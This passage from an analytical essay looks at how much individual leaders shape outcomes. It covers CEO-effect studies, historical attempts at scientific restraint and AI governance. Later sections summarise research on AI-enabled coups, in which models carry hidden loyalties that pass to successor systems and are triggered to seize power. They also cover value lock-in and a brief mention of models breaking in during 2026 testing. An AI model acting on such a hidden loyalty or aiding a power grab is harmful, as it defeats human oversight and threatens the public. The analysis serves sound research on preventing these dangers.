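4. **Chief executive.** A company may do consistently better or worse under one leader than it usually does.

The *CEO effect* is the percentage of variation that researchers attribute to the fourth step. *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives* (Crossland and Hambrick, 2007) reports a typical result for American companies. The year accounted for 4% of the variation, the industry for 12%, the company for 19% and the chief executive for 13%, which left 52% unexplained. The 13% means that differences between chief executives accounted for 13% of the differences in profitability, not that chief executives produced 13% of the profits.

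Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, listed earlier American estimates of the CEO effect ranging from 8.7% to 31.6%, most of them between 10% and 20%. They argue that the usual method understates leaders' importance because it compares each leader with an average that includes the leader's own results. Suppose a company earns 4% a year for five years, 8% for ten years under a new chief executive, and 4% for five more years under a third. The 20-year average is 6%, so the second executive seems to have added only two points, although profitability was four points higher under her than under the other two.

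Hambrick and Quigley instead judged each chief executive against the company's condition at the start of the job and rival companies' results in the same years. For 830 chief executives at 315 companies between 1992 and 2011, this method gave a CEO effect of 38.5%, while two older methods gave 16.3% and 20.4% for the same data. It also ranked individuals differently. Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM when it was losing money and is widely credited with saving it, moved from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top tenth.

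The new method may err in the other direction. It uses only two measures, recent profitability and the stock market's valuation of the company, to describe what an executive inherited. If a company has a lasting advantage that neither measure captures, such as unusually loyal customers, its profits can look like the achievement of whoever is in charge.

### How much of the effect is luck

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested the usual method on data in which leaders could not matter. He kept the real list of companies and executives but replaced every profit figure with a random number. The method still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. After subtracting what chance could produce, he concluded that only 3.9% to 5% could clearly be credited to chief executives.

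The false effect arises because most executives serve for only a few years. If two people each run the same company for four years and dice determine its profits, their averages will almost certainly differ, and the method attributes the difference to them. The size of the error depends on the number of executives per company. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) repeated the test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. It found a CEO effect of about 11% in the random data, which matches the number of executives in excess of companies (2,228) divided by the number of yearly results.

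But Fitza probably subtracted too much. The four factors explain more than half of the variation in the real data, which leaves less noise to be mistaken for a CEO effect than in random numbers, which are all noise. A standard statistical correction reduced Quigley and Graffin's estimate of the CEO effect from 18% to 13% in the real data, and from 11% to zero in the random data. They also used multilevel modelling, which accounts for executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries. This put the CEO effect at 21.8% for the real profits and 0.1% for the random ones.

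Neither correction removes luck that lasts as long as an executive's time in the job. A new chief executive may benefit from a predecessor's product or have to deal with a predecessor's mistakes, as Mary Barra did when General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge this but expect such luck to hide real differences about as often as it creates false ones. That seems too optimistic, because luck unrelated to ability generally makes results more spread out. Three equally good executives who would each have earned 6% without such luck might earn 4%, 6% and 8%, and so appear to differ in ability.

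Fitza (2017) argued in a rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use.

| Estimate for American companies | CEO effect |
|---|---|
| Lieberson and O'Connor, using profit as a share of sales | 14.5% |
| Crossland and Hambrick | 13% |
| Hambrick and Quigley, new method | 38.5% |
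| Fitza, after subtracting chance | 3.9% to 5% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% |

The baseline is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost ten, and it has probably risen. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) studied 1,015 American companies and found that the share of variation in return on assets attributed to the CEO grew from 7.8% in 1950–1969 to 15.7% in 1990–2009. A multilevel model showed a similar rise, from 13.8% to 22.9%. Over the same period, the share attributed to industry fell from 16.1% to 3.5%. Some of the influence people notice in AI executives may be typical of American chief executives today.

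Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017, and found that the other managers also had an important but smaller effect on performance.

### Profit is not the same as the effect on society

These estimates all concern a company's financial performance, which can differ greatly from its effect on everyone else. An executive who cuts safety testing may raise profits while making a disaster more likely. If an executive spends heavily on securing a model's weights, the company's accounts will include the expense but not the benefit to the public.

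Competition widens the gap between a chief executive's effect on their company and their effect on the public. If two AI companies race equally hard and one wins because it has the better chief executive, that person has a large effect on the company's profits, but the public gets much the same technology at much the same time. A chief executive can therefore have a large effect on profit and almost no net effect on when a new capability arrives.

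The closest evidence on social outcomes comes from *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* by Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022). They studied ratings of corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires on matters such as the environment, employees and human rights. They chose these ratings partly because companies decide on such policies deliberately, so luck should matter less than it does for profit. Chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. The figure was similar across six categories of policy, but larger for responsible than for irresponsible conduct.

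As with these policies, the law leaves much of the decision-making about AI safety to the company. But Wernicke and colleagues used Hambrick and Quigley's method, which tends to give high estimates. The ratings also measure what companies do, not how much difference it makes.

### Which industries leave executives most room

Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995), in *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, asked a panel of academics to rate how much managerial discretion chief executives have in 17 industries. Securities analysts who specialised in those industries largely agreed with the ratings. The researchers then identified which measurable features went with a high rating and used them to score 53 more industries. On a seven-point scale, computers scored 6.62 and perfume and cosmetics 6.60. Hotels were in the middle at 4.67, while steel production scored 2.08 and natural gas pipelines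 2.01.

The scores use data from the late 1980s, so they don't cover frontier AI, but its features suggest roughly where it would rank.

*Growth* was associated with more discretion in the ratings, and AI is growing very fast. Lieberson and O'Connor found that CEOs had a larger effect on company results in fast-growing industries, but Wangrow and colleagues describe a later study that found the opposite. The later finding makes sense if even mediocre executives do well in a growing market. Growth may give AI executives more options while making their choices matter less for profit.

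*Product novelty* points more clearly towards wide discretion. Industries that spent heavily on research and development or on advertising scored high, and heavy advertising usually goes with products that differ from one another. AI companies do a great deal of research and disagree about what to sell. Anthropic, for example, has decided to stay out of image and video generation.

*Light regulation* should also widen discretion, but Hambrick and Abrahamson found no relationship between regulation and the ratings. They could easily have missed one, since they studied only 17 industries. In a study of American airlines that Wangrow and colleagues also review, executives under regulation couldn't freely choose their route networks and spent wastefully on meals and other comforts. After deregulation, they chose more efficient strategies. So the effect of regulation may depend on whether it covers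 the decisions executives most want to make. Current AI law mostly requires disclosure and leaves those decisions to them.

*Heavy capital needs* limit executives' choices, and in this respect AI looks more like steel or pipelines than perfume. But a gas pipeline can do little except carry gas along its route, while a data centre can train a new model, serve customers or run safety tests. AI executives therefore have considerable freedom to decide how to use the computers, but much less freedom to forgo the revenue needed to pay for them.

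Whether a chief executive is a founder may matter too. Another study in the review by Wangrow and colleagues found that company performance varied more when a founder was still chief executive, and that powerful executives made the most difference in high-discretion industries. Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk all helped found the companies they lead, but Pichai did not.

Frontier AI would probably score high on discretion overall, though perhaps below computers because of its capital needs. Hambrick and Quigley tested whether such scores predict the CEO effect by dividing 32 industries into three groups. With their method, the effect was 28.3% where discretion was low, 35% where it was medium and 42.4% where it was high. But they treated this pattern as evidence for their method, so it can't also be independent evidence for the theory. Both older methods gave the lowest figure for the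 middle group.

### Why the country matters

Being in the United States also gives executives more freedom to act. Crossland and Hambrick compared 100 companies each from the United States, Germany and Japan over 15 years, and found that chief executives affected performance substantially more in the United States. They attributed the difference to national values, who owns companies and how boards work.

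Crossland and Hambrick's later study, *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011), covered 15 countries. They asked international fund managers and academics to rate how much freedom executives had in each country, according to *How Formal and Informal Institutions of Middle Eastern Countries Influence Managerial Discretion* (Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler, 2015). Ratings were higher in countries with an individualistic culture, tolerance of uncertainty, loosely enforced social norms, widely dispersed shareholders, a common-law legal system and employers who could hire and fire easily. Chief executives also had more effect on company performance in countries with higher ratings.

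The United States fits most of that description, so the leading American AI companies operate where executives in general tend to have more freedom. Chief executives normally have more freedom when share ownership is dispersed, because no large owner can interfere. At Meta, however, the dominant voter is the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so concentrated voting power increases his freedom instead of limiting it.

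### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Earlier attempts to restrain a dangerous technology are a better guide than company profits to whether one person can hold it back. One of the best known began in New York in 1939. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had realised in 1933 that if an atom split by one neutron released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. When German chemists reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium, he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb.

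On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and suggested that such results might be kept secret. In March Joliot-Curie's team published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, had found the same thing at about the same time. They asked a journal to hold their papers while Szilard's allies cabled Paris to propose that both sides withhold their results. Joliot-Curie's team replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because the press already had news of related American work. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released. By the end of the month, scientists in Germany had written to the army and the education ministry about the uses of fission.

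Szilard was hard to replace, because few physicists had thought about the danger for so long or were willing to pester colleagues about it. But his campaign changed little that spring. Joliot-Curie's refusal ended the plan, though another head of the Paris laboratory would probably have refused too, since open publication was the normal practice. Even Fermi had at first disliked the idea of secrecy.

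War changed the response. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review uranium papers sent to journals and delay any with military value. Szilard also persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his own measurements that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's figures might have exposed the mistake. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, because some German scientists suspected impurities in the graphite and purer graphite would have been expensive.

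Secrecy also had an unintended effect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Biologists had more success with a voluntary pause. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later other scientists showed a fairly easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Researchers at a conference then voted to send a letter of concern to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a group on the subject.

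In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

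Berg mattered, but others could probably have taken his place. Pollack had warned of the dangers before him, and Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who wrote the conference's letter, could have pressed for action. The pause was credible because several of the people who requested it, including Berg, were giving up their own experiments.

The outcome depended on how rivals responded. The pause lasted only months and covered a narrow set of experiments. Few laboratories had the skills to do them, most American ones depended on the same funder, and no company was yet selling a product made this way. Amodei has only one of these advantages when he asks other AI companies to slow down, which is that few organisations can do the work.

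While the pause lasted, others offset almost none of the biologists' restraint, but that restraint may still have had little effect on safety. Later research suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules within a few years.

### Gene-edited babies, 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists had debated such editing for years, and most thought it was far too early to try it on embryos that would become children. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited it but carried little legal force.

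Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an outcome that depended on one person. Many laboratories had the gene-editing tool CRISPR and could have attempted the same thing, but almost all chose not to. If He Jiankui had stopped, the twins would not have been born with edited genes. Someone else might have tried within a few years, since the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, though he didn't produce a baby in the years immediately afterwards.

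Other scientists condemned He Jiankui's work rather than racing to copy it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. His work may therefore have delayed the practice he hoped to start.

One person can break a common restraint, but creating one requires nearly everyone's agreement, so He Jiankui and Joliot-Curie had a power that Szilard and Berg lacked. If AI companies agreed to pace their work, the least cautious chief executive could have more influence over the result than the most cautious.

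### Where AI is extreme and where it is ordinary

| Condition | Fission, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Edited babies, 2018 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | None on publishing | None specific to the technique | Guidelines with weak penalties | Some, mostly on disclosure |
| Who could act | A few independent laboratories | A small, growing number of laboratories | Any skilled team with embryos | A handful of companies |
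| Novelty | Chain reaction unproven | Hazards unknown | Risks already much debated | New abilities with each model |
| Time to decide | Weeks | Months | Years | Weeks to months |

AI's lack of rules is fairly ordinary for a young technology. Szilard and Berg faced even fewer laws than Amodei does. AI looks more unusual beside mature industries that can cause great harm, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where a company needs official approval before it sells a new product.

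Earlier technologies also involved basic unknowns. In 1939, nobody knew whether a chain reaction would work. AI may differ in how often new unknowns arise. Berg's colleagues could study a fairly stable set of techniques until they understood the danger, while an AI company may replace a model before outsiders finish examining it. Physicists had only weeks to agree on secrecy in 1939, but AI executives have repeatedly faced deadlines of weeks or months.

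AI stands out most for how much a few people can command. Berg could only ask other scientists to stop, whereas Zuckerberg can give orders to one of the world's largest companies. The money at stake is also far greater than it was in any of the three earlier cases when people made their choices, and it discourages restraint. A laboratory that stopped an experiment in 1974 did not owe billions of dollars in rent. AI executives therefore seem to have unusual power over their own organisations and unusually strong financial reasons not to use it for restraint.

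The three cases support this comparison only loosely. They are famous because scientists argued over restraint, so they leave out technologies that nobody tried to slow down and refusals that made no difference. Even in a random sample of three, finding one case that clearly depended on an individual would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The cases are better evidence of how a person can matter, for instance by breaking a restraint that everyone else accepts. To estimate how often individuals matter, a researcher would have to list technologies before looking at how they turned out, and include cases such as a laboratory head quietly dropping an experiment that a rival completed a few months later.

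## Whether individual choices about AI would have lasting effects

In 1974 Paul Berg requested a pause in genetic experiments. The pause lasted only months, and biology today would probably look much the same if he had never asked for it. A chief executive who delays a model, or a president who signs an order on AI, may likewise change what happens over the next year but have no lasting effect.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

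The philosopher William MacAskill separates three things that people often run together when they call an event important. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, apply them to any feature of the world, such as a law or a custom. *Persistence* is how long the feature lasts. *Contingency* is the fraction of that time that depends on the act in question. *Significance* is the average value the feature adds per year during the time that depends on the act. Multiplying the three gives the value due to the act:

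change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose an official introduces a safety rule that lasts 100 years, and without her someone else would have introduced it 20 years later. The rule's persistence is 100 years, but its contingency is only 0.2, so she is responsible for 20 years of it. Factories still use Charles Hall's way of smelting aluminium, but its contingency is close to zero because Paul Héroult found it independently.

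The rough measure of sensitivity introduced at the start can include persistence if its last term, the size of the effect, is split in two:

lasting sensitivity = |p(person) − p(replacement)| × surviving share × effect per year × years it lasts

The surviving share is now an average over the whole period, and together with the gap it measures roughly the same thing as contingency. The table compares two choices, using invented numbers.

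| | Delaying one dangerous model | Writing a rule that might become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between person and replacement | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Surviving share | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effect per year | 100 | 5 |
| Years it lasts | 2 | 1,000 |
| Lasting sensitivity | 20 | 100 |

The rule scores five times as high as the delay, although it has much less effect in any one year. This assumes the rule lasts 1,000 years. If it has only a 1% chance of lasting that long and otherwise lasts ten years, its average life is about 20 years and its score falls to 2. The rule matters more than the delay only if its chance of lasting 1,000 years is above about 19%. Two people who agree about the executives and their rivals could therefore still disagree about which choice matters more, if they estimate that chance differently.

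MacAskill and colleagues warn that when the factors are uncertain, multiplying their separate averages can give the wrong answer. The error could be large with AI because a leader unusual enough to seize power would probably also try to keep it, so the gap and the duration would tend to be large together.

### Why most effects fade or cancel out

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can deliberately influence the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call this the washing-out hypothesis, the idea that the expected difference between two options shrinks so quickly over time that their near-term effects matter most. They accept it for some decisions but not for the most important ones a society faces.

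Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, distinguishes two ways a choice can matter little in the long run. One is that its effects fade. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences between the most and least bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

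Researchers have found a few effects that may have lasted. The plough may have changed norms about fertility and about which work women do. The slave trade may have permanently lowered trust in the African regions it hit hardest. The Catholic Church may have shaped personality traits that are now common in Western countries. Thorstad points out that other researchers dispute many of these findings, and that most of these causes also had enormous effects at the time. The findings mostly concern norms and attitudes, while the bombing studies measured population and wealth. If the findings hold, a choice that changes what people or AI systems value might outlast one that changes how many data centres a country has.

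The other possibility is that good and bad effects cancel out when people estimate them in advance, because nobody can tell which to expect. Rome's destruction of Carthage clearly changed Western history, but Thorstad doubts that anyone can say even now whether the change was for the better. Outcomes that wash out in this way are still agent-sensitive, since a different Roman decision would have produced a different world. But the uncertainty limits what leaders can do on purpose, because an executive could change the next century enormously without having any idea how to improve it.

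Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. Even if he is right, a choice about AI could still shape the next two hundred years.

Greaves and MacAskill's main reply is that some states of the world, most obviously human extinction, tend to last once the world enters them. If the world could soon settle into one of several such states, an act that changes how likely each one is has an effect that doesn't fade. The question for AI is whether a few people's choices could lead to such a state.

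### The principles that companies train into models

The companies that make AI models write documents describing how the models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. Very few people write these documents. Anthropic's acknowledgements credit Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, with most of the constitution it published in January 2026, and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of it.

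More than a billion people use AI, so a small change in the wording of a model's guidelines can reach many of them. As a hypothetical example, if a model gives a billion answers a day and one paragraph of its guidelines changes one answer in 10,000, that paragraph changes 100,000 answers a day. Most of those changes will be trivial, but some will affect whether a person trusts a rumour, leaves a job or reports a crime.

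The document's author has less influence than the document itself, because colleagues revise the drafts and executives decide what to adopt. Training also doesn't reliably produce the behaviour the document describes, as the break-ins during testing in 2026 showed.

A company can rewrite the text that guides its models' behaviour whenever it likes, and OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance when it reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. But a principle could last longer than its original wording if rivals copy it, users come to expect it, or companies use today's models to train and grade their successors. The last of these may matter most as AI systems take over more of the research, because a flaw or a virtue in one model could then pass to the next without anyone choosing it again.

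If people at competing companies independently reach the same principles, replacing any one of them will change little. The companies' documents agree on a good deal. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles. OpenAI's October revision has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. In September Microsoft published a draft code for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

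OpenAI has also moved closer to Anthropic's method. It said it made the October changes because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Anthropic had already explained its reasons at length in its constitution, and generally preferred judgement to fixed rules.

This could mean that the authors are interchangeable, because all three companies face similar customers, regulators and accidents. But OpenAI made its changes nine months after Anthropic published its constitution, so some of the resemblance may come from copying. If so, Askell and her colleagues mattered more than the resemblance suggests, because their choices spread beyond Anthropic. The similarity between the California and New York laws could likewise have come from shared pressures or from copying.

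The documents may also agree on ordinary requests but differ on rare ones with much higher stakes. Microsoft's draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. A rule that puts human control first doesn't settle what a model should do when one group of people tries to take control from everyone else.

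### How a small group could seize power with AI

A coup normally takes the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running, and other armed units have to stay out of it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, describes much the same danger. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

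1. Governments and armed forces hand important work to AI systems, so leaders depend less on human staff.
2. A head of state or a company's leaders gain special control over those systems. They might openly train the systems to obey one person, secretly give them a hidden loyalty, or keep the most capable models for themselves.
3. The group uses that control to seize power. It might order military AI systems to act, activate the hidden loyalty, or hack into the systems that would have resisted.
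4. With the main institutions in its hands, the group uses AI to watch for opposition and prevent a counter-coup.

The second step could happen years before the third. An AI system with a hidden loyalty might pass it to the systems it helps to build, until the armed forces are using some of them. The group might not need many such systems. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

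Davidson and colleagues propose a check for most of these steps. Companies can train models to refuse to help with coups, let independent teams test whether they do, and audit the models for hidden loyalties. Strong security makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model or use a version without safeguards. Companies can also give several independent bodies access to their best models, so that no single group has exclusive access. Governments can buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

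Other obstacles already exist. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. A successful coup would also capture only one government, and no government today makes all the world's important decisions. Rivalry between AI companies is another obstacle, because it is hard for a company to keep the best system to itself when a competitor is three months behind. The danger grows if self-improving AI turns a short lead into an overwhelming one.

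The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how hard the checks could be to apply in practice. The appeals court saw a security risk in a supplier's influence over its own models, and a hidden loyalty would be an extreme case of that risk. But a government that removes all of a supplier's limits also removes one obstacle to an illegal order. A model that obeys only the law, rather than its maker or the official using it, would avoid both problems, though someone would have to decide how it interprets the law.

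In this scenario, executives and heads of government have enormous leverage, and so do a few people in less prominent jobs. An engineer who controls access to a model's weights, or an official who insists on a second supplier, could prevent a seizure of power years before anyone attempted it. When 80,000 Hours wrote its article, it knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, so one competent person may be hard to replace.

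### Whether such power could become permanent

Most dictatorships end within decades, so a coup doesn't by itself change the distant future. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of society is very hard to change for a very long time.

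Their argument has three parts, the first of which is that AI could preserve a set of values exactly. Institutions now drift partly because nobody can ask their founders about new problems. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions indefinitely, and comparing several copies of it would protect against damage. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

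Next, AI systems could carry out those values without changing them. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about this, since the goals of an AI system that keeps learning might gradually change. An institution could guard against that by restarting an original copy for each important decision, or by letting many slightly different copies vote. The argument also depends on researchers learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably.

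Finally, an institution with unrivalled military and economic power could stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that this is likely. They also allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change, and that most people might want similar things after long reflection. If so, it would matter much less who was in charge at the start.

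Historical evidence is mixed on how much difference it would make if rulers did not die of old age. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer, because rivals, rebels and bad decisions remove most dictators before old age does. Locking in a regime would therefore require dealing with all of those threats as well as mortality.

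MacAskill thinks AI might make the effects of individual choices last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. Superintelligent advisers would help rulers avoid mistakes, loyal AI forces would prevent rebellion, and a single dominant world power would have no outside rival. He thinks these conditions needn't all be in place at the start, because a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

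Whether that works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 10% chance of falling in every round. Its chance of still being in power after ten rounds is about 35%, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Past governments have never kept reducing their risk like that, and MacAskill's argument depends on AI making it possible.

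He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the good and bad possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement, not a calculation. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had relied on, later co-wrote a fuller argument, *AGI and Lock-in*, but nobody can test it until the technology exists.

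If lock-in is possible, whoever holds power when it becomes possible would have most of the influence over it, and that may not be anyone in power now. Today's executives and officials would matter mainly by affecting who those people are and what limits they face. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator, and MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty nearly permanent by building it into both sides' military AI, once each could check what the other's systems were really trained to do. The treaty's negotiators could have more lasting influence, good or bad, than almost any diplomat in history.

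### Losing control without anyone choosing it

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a lasting change that could happen without any leader intending it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpaying workers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and institutions may slowly stop serving people even if no AI system rebels and no politician plans a coup.

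Each step could look sensible to the person taking it. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have lower costs. A finance ministry starts to worry more about AI companies than about voters, because the companies pay most of the tax. Those companies then have more influence over the next law, which makes the process harder to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into society and for which responsibility is spread across many people.

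The outcome would be very persistent but would depend very little on which leader was in charge. An executive who refused to automate would lose business to one who automated, so a different executive would change little. Officials would have somewhat more influence, because a legislature can change the incentives for every company at once, for example by taxing AI profits and paying every citizen a share. But a country that did this alone might fall behind others.

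Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments are authoritarian. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, became rich from it and remained a democracy. This suggests that incentives don't determine everything and that choices made before the oil revenue can last. If AI follows the same pattern, the people who design public institutions in the next few years could matter a great deal, but there would be thousands of them and few would have much influence alone.

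### If organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect less sudden change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital that gets a better model still has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

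On this view, the chief executives of AI companies have less influence than their prominence suggests. A model released six weeks late makes little difference to a hospital that will take three years to adopt it. Regulators, managers and professional bodies have more influence, because they decide where and how people use AI. Slow adoption also gives society time to notice and correct bad decisions, so early choices are less likely to last. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform institutions and invest in society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

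They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that adoption inside AI companies has been fast. So slow adoption across the economy doesn't rule out very rapid change in a few organisations.

That difference matters most for the seizure of power. A coup requires only one army or security service to reorganise around AI, not every hospital and school. An organisation with a single chain of command, a large budget and a feared rival may adopt AI much faster than the rest of society. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about nearly all of AI's effects while a few officials still had great influence over one of the most lasting. How quickly armed forces let AI systems act without human approval is a better guide to that influence than how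 quickly offices adopt chatbots.
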